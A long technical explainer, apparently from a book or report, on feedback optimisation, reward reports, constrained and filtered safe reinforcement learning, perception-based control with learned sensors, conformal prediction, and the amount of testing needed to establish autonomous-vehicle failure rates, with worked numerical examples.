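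Control theory offers a method called feedback optimisation, which steers a system towards a goal without a full model of it. The controller measures the outcome, estimates how the outcome responds to its settings, and changes the settings a little in the direction that improves the goal. In the two-topic example, a platform that wants average interest to return to 0.55 could adjust the share s of topic A after each round:

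s(t+1) = s(t) − η(p(t) − 0.55).

If s and p both start at 0.84 and the step size η is 0.025, the gap halves in about 33 rounds. Setting s directly to 0.55 would halve it in about seven, but would leave an error if something else, such as advertising elsewhere, also pushed people towards A. Feedback optimisation, by contrast, keeps adjusting s until the measured interest reaches the target. The step size has to suit how fast people change. Here the loop becomes unstable if η exceeds 1, because the platform then changes its recommendations faster than interest can respond.

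To use this method, the platform has to measure interest separately from exposure. It could show some users random items and record their choices, though this would make some recommendations worse. A preference-shift penalty is harder to use because it requires an estimate of how the same people's preferences would have changed under a different recommender. To make that estimate, Carroll and colleagues need an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and preferably past data from many different recommenders. Predictions can be checked only against people's choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

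### Who chooses the target?

The controller that returns interest to 0.55 would steer it to 0.9 just as well with a different number in the formula. Control theory can determine whether a target is reachable, how quickly the loop will get there and whether it will stay, but not whether 0.55 is better than 0.84. The user may be glad that she discovered topic A, and her original interest also came from earlier influences. For a similar reason, Carroll and colleagues warn against freezing people's initial preferences. Their alternative, the random recommender, is also a choice, since it makes the mix of available content the standard for what counts as natural.

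The police correction also has a target, since Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive police in proportion to its crime. A city could instead aim for equal response times, or take into account the harm that heavy patrols do to residents, and more accurate crime data would not settle which goal is right.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues conclude that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. They propose that developers publish Reward Reports, which record what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and how its effects change over time. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) add that a report should state what evidence would challenge the designers' assumptions, and they work through an example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Publishing a report doesn't damp a feedback loop by itself, but it gives regulators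 and users specific claims to contest, and the developer has to name a warning sign before good ratings arrive. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised to block launches over problems with deception or personality, for example, even if user tests look good.

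## How can a learned policy be kept within safe limits?

A machine pursuing an agreed target usually also needs limits it must not cross, such as a robot arm's maximum force or a car's minimum distance from a pedestrian. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the lowest level, training only encourages the policy to stay within the limits. At the middle level, the policy stays within them with a stated probability, and at the highest, it does so at every step. Two common reinforcement learning methods, penalties in the reward and limits on the average cost, provide only the lowest level.

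### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract points from the reward whenever the policy breaks the limit. The best policy can still break the limit if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. Suppose a delivery robot gains 5 points by taking a shortcut with a 1 per cent chance of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is less than 500 points, the best policy takes the shortcut. With a larger penalty, the best policy avoids it, but the robot still has to collide during training before the algorithm can learn how large the penalty is.

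In simple problems, the designer can calculate how large a penalty is needed to enforce a limit. Suppose a vehicle would do its job best by moving 5 metres in the next step and loses (u − 5)² points for moving any other distance u, but it must not move more than 3 metres. With a penalty of w points for each metre above 3, the best distance is 5 − w/2 until w reaches 4, and exactly 3 from then on. With a squared penalty, w(u − 3)², the best distance is 3 + 2/(1 + w), which is 3.4 metres for w = 4 and 3.02 for w = 99 but never reaches 3. Schoellig and colleagues give the general rule that in convex problems a linear penalty enforces the limit exactly if its weight is large enough.

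The weight must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, which is 4 here and measures how fast the loss would fall if the designer relaxed the limit. In reinforcement learning, nobody knows this number beforehand, the problem is rarely convex, and training seldom finds the exact optimum. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), badly chosen weights can lead a policy to neglect a requirement or prioritize it over everything else. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, reports a case where none of the 20 values on a grid worked as a fixed penalty, but 15 worked as step sizes for an algorithm that adjusts the penalty automatically. The paper acknowledges that a finer grid might have contained a fixed penalty that worked, and that penalties suit quantities with no clear threshold.

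Penalties can also encourage a policy to break a safety limit. Some training methods enforce a limit by making the episode more likely to end when the policy breaks it, which reduces the reward the policy can collect. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this reduces the penalties too. If high power use normally carries a penalty of 10 points and a violation raises the termination probability to 0.8, the penalty falls to 2 points. A policy that uses a lot of power then has a reason to break the limit. To prevent this, the paper makes every reward term non-negative, so that the policy earns points for saving power instead of losing them for using it.

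### Limits on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward separate from a cost that counts violations. The cost might be 1 for each contact with a hazard and 0 otherwise. Let J be the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the budget. The problem is to maximise J while keeping J_C ≤ d. The usual algorithm works on the Lagrangian,

L = J − λ(J_C − d).

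It changes the policy in the direction that raises L, and it adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty, by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

The weight rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this rule as an integral controller, which reacts to the sum of all past errors. Such controllers tend to overshoot, because the sum is still large when the error reaches zero.

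The vehicle with the 3-metre limit shows the effect. Suppose training changes its distance x in small gradient steps,

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1[2(5 − x(t)) − λ(t)],

and λ is the sum of all past excesses over 3 metres. Starting from x = 5 and λ = 0, the distance falls to 3 after six rounds. At that moment λ is at its peak of 8.7, more than twice the correct value of 4. It therefore drives the distance down to 1.8 by round ten. Then λ falls too far, and from round 16 the vehicle breaks the limit again, reaching 3.7 metres. Stooke and colleagues observed similar waves in simulated robots, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

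A proportional term, which reacts to the present error, damps these waves. If λ is the same sum plus 5(x − 3), the distance goes from 5 to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, and the excess keeps halving without undershoot. The sum is still necessary because the proportional term alone gives no penalty when the excess is zero, so the distance would settle at 3.57 metres instead of 3. A derivative term reacts to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise λ before the cost reaches the budget. Together the three terms form a PID controller, one of the most widely used designs in industry.

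Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and gave high rewards with fewer violations than the ordinary Lagrangian method. In one task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term also prevented the cost from overshooting the budget. A much faster integral update also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

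*CSPO* (2026) notes that the PID method has more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an observer that estimates disturbances to the cost during training and cancels them. In simulated benchmarks, this lowered the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent. The method also starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the budget. This avoids abrupt swings but deliberately allows violations early in training, which is risky for a robot that learns on its own hardware. Damping does not prevent violations during training either. In the vehicle example with the proportional term, every round of training is above the limit.

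After training, the constraint still holds only on average. A budget of one contact per episode allows 99 episodes with no contact and one with 100 contacts. That may be acceptable for wear on a robot's joints, but not for collisions with people. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) therefore separates limits on totals from limits on each step, and limits on expected values from limits on probabilities. Its example of a limit on a total is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that met this limit only on average would strand its passengers on some trips, so the designer should instead limit the probability that the battery runs out.

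*Saute RL* (2022) compared mean and extreme costs while training a simulated car. A PID multiplier gave a lower mean cost per episode than an unconstrained policy (13.7 against 19.9) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 68). The paper's own method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. This lowered the mean cost to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, with a slightly lower task reward.

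Another way to control individual states is to give each one its own multiplier, computed by a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such a network makes the oscillations worse. To damp them, it added an immediate response to violations.

### Barrier functions

A limit that must hold at every step requires a safety filter, which uses a model to check each action the policy proposes. The policy can be any neural network, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

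It isn't enough to check that the next state is within the limit, since a violation may already be unavoidable by then. The filter has to keep the system inside a set of states from which some available action always keeps it in the set. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. A control barrier function h is non-negative exactly on this set. In the form used by Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, each step may use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin. The filter then finds the smallest correction that meets this condition:

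minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x).

Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from an obstacle, h is the gap, and η is 0.3, so the vehicle may close at most 30 per cent of the gap in each step. The filter would let a first move of 2 metres through unchanged, but it shortens a proposed move of 5 metres to 3, which leaves a gap of 7. The next move can be at most 2.1 metres and the one after that 1.47. After ten steps at the limit the gap is still 28 centimetres, and it never reaches zero.

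The first correction solves the same problem as the penalty example, which is to stay as close to 5 metres as possible without exceeding 3, but the filter solves it exactly and without a penalty weight. When the constraint is linear in the action, this is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time the constraint is linear in the action if the action enters the dynamics linearly, even when the dynamics depend on the state in a complicated way.

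### Adding momentum

The example assumes that the vehicle can stop at will. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car will hit it at about 17 m/s even under full braking. The safe set therefore cannot include every state with a positive gap, because in some of those states a collision is already unavoidable.

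A filter that uses only the gap would also act too late. At ten steps a second, the car closes 2 metres per step, so the 30 per cent rule has no effect until the gap is below 6.7 metres. Stopping from there would take 30 m/s², six times what the brakes can deliver. The quadratic programme then has no solution, because no available action meets the constraint.

The safe set has to include speed. With v for speed, the margin

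h = gap − v²/10

is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Under full braking h stays constant, so the car can always keep it from becoming negative. In continuous time, a simple rule is that h may fall by at most h metres per second. If a is the acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − va/5. At 20 metres a second, the rule therefore requires a ≤ (h − 20)/4.

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed at 20 m/s |
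|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 60 metres the policy may hold its speed but not accelerate. From there the filter brakes harder and harder, but never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. The barrier is valid because it accounts for this limit. Such a barrier function is hard to find for most nonlinear machines, and Schoellig and colleagues add that the result usually covers only part of the true safe set. The filter then blocks some safe actions.

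### Computing the safe set backwards

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by calculation. It starts with the states that violate the limit, adds the states from which every action leads to a violation, and repeats until no more states qualify. The states left over form the largest possible safe set. In discrete time the calculation solves

V(x) = min(g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))),

where g is the margin to the limit in the present state. V is then the smallest margin that the best possible policy would reach from x onwards. This is Bellman's equation with a minimum in place of the sum of rewards. For a car that can stop in time, V is the gap left after full braking, which is the function h above. To allow for disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst one at every step.

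Bellman's curse of dimensionality also applies to computing V on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for gap and speed, but 10²⁴ for the twelve variables that describe a drone's position, orientation and motion. Once V has been computed, a filter can look it up with little computation and use it like a barrier function.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. The approximation has to be most accurate at the edge of the safe set, where ordinary training data may be sparse. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses optimal control theory to generate trajectories along this edge and trains the network on them. The resulting filter assists human drivers when a car is near its handling limits.

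*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a learned V to a robot hand. The simplest filter of this type doesn't change the policy's actions until a violation is imminent, then switches abruptly to a fallback policy. Using V as a barrier function instead gives smoother corrections, because the filter starts to adjust the actions earlier.

But a learned V can be wrong in some states and give a false guarantee there. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that approximating reachability may weaken safety guarantees. Unless someone verifies the network, its output is only a candidate barrier, much like the learned Lyapunov functions described earlier.

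### Keeping a backup plan

Predictive safety filters avoid computing a large safe set in advance. At every step, the filter searches for a plan that respects all limits and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. Among these plans, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the action the learned policy proposed. It carries out that first action and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. If it finds no better plan at the next step, it can follow the backup to the safe set and keep the machine there.

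Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 45 metres from the obstacle, and the filter plans in steps of one second. The policy's chosen action is to hold the speed. After one second, the gap would be 25 metres, but the car needs 40 to stop, so no safe plan can start with that action. The smallest correction is to brake at 3.6 m/s². After one second the car is then moving at 16.4 metres a second with a gap of 26.8 metres, which is its stopping distance. The backup plan from there is to brake fully until the car stops.

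The horizon has to be long enough for the vehicle to stop. Stopping from 20 metres a second takes four seconds, so with a two-second horizon the filter would find no valid plan even on an empty road. A longer horizon lets the filter accept more actions but requires more computation. The optimisation is a quadratic programme if the dynamics and limits are linear, and a harder, non-convex problem otherwise.

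*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples many action sequences instead of solving the optimisation exactly. Its safety guarantee depends on the stored backup, provided that the filter has found a safe sequence at the start. Many robots can use a sequence that slows them to a stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its final safe set might be a holding circle. Model predictive shielding is simpler. It simulates one fixed backup policy and switches to it if that policy couldn't keep the system safe after the proposed action. This takes less computation, but it can block actions that would be safe with a different backup.

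Most of the results in this section come from simulation, so they give little idea of how often a filter would fail over thousands of hours on a real machine.

### What can break the guarantee

Each of these filters depends on the accuracy of its model. On a wet road the brakes might deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, which would increase the stopping distance to 50 metres. A car that starts to brake at 40 metres would then reach the obstacle at about 9 metres a second. The designer can prevent this by assuming 4 m/s² at all times, but on a dry road the car would then keep 10 metres more distance than it needs. To allow for ice, where the brakes might deliver 2 m/s², the car would have to start braking 100 metres away. Data collected during operation could narrow the range of braking rates the designer has to allow for, though the filter would then depend on a model that is still being learned.

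Timing can also break the guarantee. *Physical AI* notes that a proof in continuous time does not automatically cover a controller that acts at intervals or after a delay. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres during a 0.2-second delay between the camera image and the brakes. A predictive filter must also finish its optimisation in time, and its guarantee does not cover every way the solver can fail. Proving the filter's software correct does not solve these problems. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which adds a formally verified supervisor to a robot, acknowledges that the guarantee applies mainly to the supervisor's decisions and not to the whole robot in the real world.

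The filter can also work as intended while the policy performs badly. Suppose a policy trained without a filter repeatedly outputs commands that would drive a car straight at an obstacle. The filter stops the car every time, but it may never steer around the obstacle because it makes only the smallest correction at each step. Wu and Drgoňa make the same general criticism, that short-sighted corrections can spoil the whole trajectory.

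One remedy is to train the policy with the filter on. Schoellig and colleagues tested this in simulation, training a policy to swing up and balance a pole on a cart whose position must stay between −1 and 2.4. With a barrier filter on throughout training, the cart stayed within the limits and the policy reached high rewards after fewer interactions than without the filter. This is only one small example, and a suitable filter was available from the start. A policy trained this way may also come to depend on the filter, because training never exposes it to the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposes.

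Wu and Drgoňa try to make the filter unnecessary. They train a neural network policy on a known model of the system, with penalties for breaking the barrier condition. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite number of training samples is enough for the policy to respect the limits. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. One assumption is that from every state in the safe set, some sequence of actions meets the barrier condition. For the car, this would be false if the safe set were defined by the gap alone, so the designer still has to find a valid safe set. Errors in the model can also make the policy unsafe.

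### Choosing between the methods

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three methods for heating and cooling control: a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian and a filter. Only the filter uses a model to enforce the requirement. The table extends this comparison to the other methods. The guarantees it lists hold only if the designer's model and assumptions are correct.

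| Method | What the designer needs | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | a penalty weight | nothing in general | the right weight is unknown |
| Lagrangian, with or without PID | a cost budget | average cost within budget, if training converges | violations during training and rare large ones afterwards |
| Barrier filter | a model and a valid barrier | the limit holds at every step | valid barriers are hard to find |
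| Reachability filter | a model and bounds on disturbances | the limit holds at every step, with the largest safe set | computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Predictive filter | a model and a small final safe set | the limit holds at every step if a safe plan exists at the start | each optimisation must finish in time |

A limit on average wear, energy use or discomfort is often enough, and it needs no model. If a single violation could injure someone, the designer needs a filter and a model accurate enough to support it. Using both methods also helps, because a policy trained to meet an average limit should propose fewer unsafe actions, which leaves the filter less to correct.

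All three filters also assume the state is known. If the true gap is 39 metres but the car's sensor reports 45, the barrier filter brakes at only 3.75 m/s². At the true gap, even full braking would no longer prevent a collision.

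## What goes wrong when a controller relies on a learned sensor?

Most machines have to estimate their state from sensors that reveal only part of it, a condition called partial observability. For example, a single camera image may show where a car is but not how fast it is moving. Comparing two images helps, but if each position is off by up to 5 centimetres and the images are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed can still be off by up to 1 metre a second.

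The classical answer is to combine the measurements with a model. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from its current estimate, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. It moves further when the sensor noise is small compared with the disturbances. For the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with a random disturbance of variance 1, and a sensor that reports x plus noise of variance 1, the best correction is 66 per cent of the gap between the prediction and the measurement. If the variance of the sensor noise rises to 10, the best correction falls to 41 per cent.

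The controller applies the LQR gain, 0.79 in this system, to the estimate as if it were the true state. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and the model is exact, no other controller has a lower expected cost. Control engineers call this combination LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström attribute its popularity partly to its formulas for the optimal controller and its use in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models were often available.

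### Doyle's counterexample

LQR has generous stability margins when the controller receives the exact state. In continuous time and with the usual cost, the loop stays stable as long as the actuator responds more than half as strongly as the designer assumed, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margins are guaranteed once a Kalman filter supplies the state.

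His example has two state variables, of which the sensor measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v,

where w is a disturbance and v is sensor noise. The designer assumes that the actuator has strength 1, but its real strength is m. Let q be the penalty on deviations and σ the intensity of the disturbance. The LQR gain on each state variable is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects each estimate with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

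m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 6 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than expected. If the controller received the exact state, the same LQR gain would tolerate any actuator strength above 0.47 times the expected value. If q and σ rise to 10,000, the loop tolerates an increase in actuator strength of only about 0.01 per cent.

The margin is small because the filter uses the actuator's assumed strength to predict the effect of each action. If the actuator is stronger than assumed, the prediction is wrong, the filter treats the difference as a disturbance, and the controller reacts to it. High gains amplify this error. Doyle noted that engineers often lowered the penalty on action or assumed larger disturbances to make a design less sensitive, but in his example both changes shrink the margin. Some LQG controllers are robust, but the designer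 has to check each one.

### Errors that depend on where the machine goes

A camera with a neural network is harder to work with than Doyle's sensor. Recht pointed out in 2020 that classical control mostly assumes estimation errors are either Gaussian or within the same limit everywhere, and that the errors of machine learning systems are neither. These errors also depend on the state. For example, images blur at high speed, and laser rays bounce off surfaces at certain angles. For a robot that follows another by camera, *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that errors grow towards the edge of the camera's view. That is also where the robot is about to lose sight of its leader, so a moderate error can make an unsafe position look safe.

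A controller affects how accurate its sensor is by influencing which states the system visits, and a network's accuracy on a test set doesn't capture this. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an extreme example. Suppose a system's next state is 1.2 times its current state x plus the control input u. The sensor reads the state perfectly between −10 and 10, except at exactly x = 5, where it reads 0. It also reads 0 everywhere outside that range. A test on random states within the range would almost certainly find no error. The controller chooses u = target − 1.2 × reading, which reaches any target in one step if the reading is right. It moves the state from 0 to a target of 5, where the sensor reads 0. For the next target, 9, it therefore applies u = 9, and the state jumps to 1.2 × 5 + 9 = 15. The sensor again reads 0, so with a target of 0 the controller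 does nothing and the state grows by 20 per cent a step, even though every target was within the range where the sensor had tested well.

### Staying near the training data

A guarantee for the loop therefore needs a limit on the error at every state the machine might reach. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive one for a machine with known linear dynamics and a learned map from images to positions. They assume that the error is at most R₀ at the training points and grows by at most S for each unit of distance from the nearest one, up to a radius r. If D is the largest distance from the training data and e the largest perception error, then

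e ≤ R₀ + S·D.

The controller determines the other half of the loop. Let δ be how far the machine would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and Φ the most by which the loop can amplify a perception error into a deviation of the state. Then

D ≤ δ + Φ·e.

Each limit depends on the other, since perception is accurate near the training data and the machine stays near the data if perception is accurate. Combining them gives

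D ≤ (δ + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ).

This works only if SΦ is below 1 and the result is no larger than r. Dean and colleagues write both requirements as one condition on the controller:

Φ ≤ (1 − δ/r)/(S + R₀/r).

It is a small-gain condition in which the two components are the sensor and the controlled machine. For the 1.2 system with u = −k × reading, Φ equals k/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

| Gain k | Amplification Φ | S must be below |
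|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 0.05 |

If R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.5, r = 2 and δ = 0.4, the condition requires Φ to be at most 1.45. A gain of 0.7 just meets it and keeps the state within 1.8 of the training data. With this gain, the perception error stays below (R₀ + Sδ)/(1 − SΦ) = 1. (The formula printed in the paper omits the S before δ.) A gain of 0.3 fails the condition because it damps the loop too weakly.

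Small-gain conditions are often too strict, but Dean and colleagues prove that for some systems this condition can't be relaxed. In the 1.2 system, for example, if the sensor underreports every deviation by about 71 per cent, a gain of 0.7 acts like a gain of 0.2, and deviations no longer die out.

### How much data does this take?

To estimate S, the engineer has to sample densely around each training point and measure how fast the error grows. With ten samples along each dimension, this takes 100 samples per training point for two state variables and a million for six, regardless of the number of pixels. Dean and Recht find similar growth for a simple perception method that averages the positions of similar training images. Halving their bound on the extra cost takes about 64 times as much data if the images depend on two position variables and about 1,000 times as much for six. Recht called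 such dense sampling impractical. He added that reasonable demonstrations work without it, which suggests that the guarantee requires much more data than ordinary operation does.

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated vehicle had simplified dynamics, and its perception used either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a method that matched each image against about 200 reference images. Controllers that met the condition kept the system near the training data. Standard LQG controllers and controllers designed for worst-case noise without the condition let it drift away until perception failed.

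Later experiments by Dean and Recht show that a small drift can be enough to cause failure. They trained a simulated drone's perception on circles with radii of about 35 to 45 metres. The drone could follow an ellipse with semi-axes of 38 and 40 metres, but on one with semi-axes of 32 and 40 metres it left the sampled region and lost stability. Its perception briefly recovered, but the drone did not return to its path. A simulated car failed even on a route through well-sampled positions, because the training images covered too few headings. The car completed the route when it used SLAM, which adds new images to its map while driving.

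An error bound can also make a safety filter more robust. According to *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), Dean and colleagues developed robust barrier functions for this purpose. If a car's sensor can overestimate the gap to an obstacle by up to 6 metres, the filter can subtract 6 metres from every reading. A car that needs 40 metres to stop would then have to brake fully when the sensor reports 46 metres, which is 6 metres earlier than necessary if the reading is right.

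### Calibrated error sets

Conformal prediction replaces the worst-case limit with one that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record 99 runs of a car, note the largest perception error in each, and take the 90th smallest as the limit. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 runs. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being within the limit, whatever the distribution of the errors.

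The method assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Each run counts as one data point because successive moments within it depend on each other. Engineers can instead compute a separate bound for each moment, but over 100 steps each bound would have to hold 99.9 per cent of the time, which requires at least 999 runs.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use such bounds in a worst-case design check. They divide the state space into regions, compute a bound for each, and calculate every state the machine could reach if its errors stayed within these bounds. They also split the permitted risk among the regions, so if the total is 10 per cent, one region's bound may fail in 4 per cent of runs and another's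 in 6. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. The guarantee requires known dynamics and covers only the controller that produced the calibration runs.

That last restriction is a problem because engineers often compute a bound in order to change the controller, which then produces different data. For example, if a small bound lets the car drive faster, its images blur more, and the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) handles part of this problem by assuming that a policy changes which states occur but not the distribution of errors in a given state.

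Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, study the same circularity where it comes from other agents instead of a camera. A car plans around a prediction of a pedestrian's path plus a safety margin. Changing the margin changes how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrian walks. Their method adds an allowance for this reaction. If the current margin is r and the bound measured under the current policy is a smaller number q, the next margin is

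(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ limits how far the others' paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. In their test with simulated quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.8 metres instead of 1.31. After five updates it was about 1 metre. This is the retraining loop of performative prediction again. The proof of convergence requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this test, although the margin did settle.

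In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the pedestrian was supposed to stay within the margin in 90 per cent of runs. The corrected method met this target with a margin of about 0.78. The share fell to nearly zero with a margin of 0.54 that was calibrated once and never updated, and also in early rounds when Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated each time without the allowance. A pedestrian outside the margin isn't necessarily in danger, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car. No method caused a collision in the quadcopter test, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The larger uncertainty is κ, because nobody has a reliable upper limit on how strongly real pedestrians react.

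Another option is to reweight the calibration data. If a tenth of the old runs went through a dark tunnel and half of the new ones will, each tunnel run gets five times its old weight. This requires some tunnel runs in the old data and an estimate of how much the probability of each situation has changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited practical use. Adaptive methods avoid the estimate by widening the bound after it has failed too often. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), these methods generally can't give a probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system. The paper instead calculates the largest shift a policy update could cause and uses it to extend guarantees for barrier and Lyapunov functions to the new policy.

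### From pixels to actions

Robust design and conformal prediction both keep a state estimate between the camera and the controller. End-to-end training removes the estimate, so a single network turns images into actions. The designer no longer has to decide which quantities to estimate, and the training objective penalises perception errors only as far as they affect the task. The policy can also learn to avoid situations where it sees poorly. The racing drone Swift kept its state estimate and encouraged the same behaviour with a reward for keeping the next gate in view. But without an explicit estimate, the designer has no estimation error to bound, and a safety filter has no distance or speed to check. Dean and colleagues knew of no earlier work on control from images, end-to-end or otherwise, that guaranteed safety or performance.

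*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) presents a method for estimating the chance that a run will stay safe when the controller works directly from images. It uses a world model, which is a network trained to forecast future observations, and a second network that classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. On long tasks this worked better than a single network that predicted safety directly. Forecasts become less realistic the further ahead they reach, so the method also adapts the second network to forecast images and calibrates the estimated chance with conformal prediction. It needs no equations for the machine or the camera. But the calibration applies to runs like those in the data, and if an operator starts to intervene whenever the estimated chance is low, later runs will differ from them.

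## How much evidence does it take to show that an autonomous system is safe?

Calibration can show how often a sensor's error stays within a bound, but passengers need to know how often the whole machine fails. Recht asked what kind of testing could establish a failure rate as low as the aerospace standard of about one in a billion. The most direct test is to run the machine and count its failures.

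### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p that would have made the run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they can't rule out solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

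p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system runs for n trials or hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 landings without a crash, for example, a drone's true crash rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that a machine fails at most once per billion hours, engineers need three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 1,000 machines 342 years. If there is one failure during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run for 4.7 billion hours in total.

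Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

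Most cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate takes even more miles than showing that it is below a limit. If x people die, the relative error from chance is about 1.96/√x, so an error of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher.

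### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

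| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

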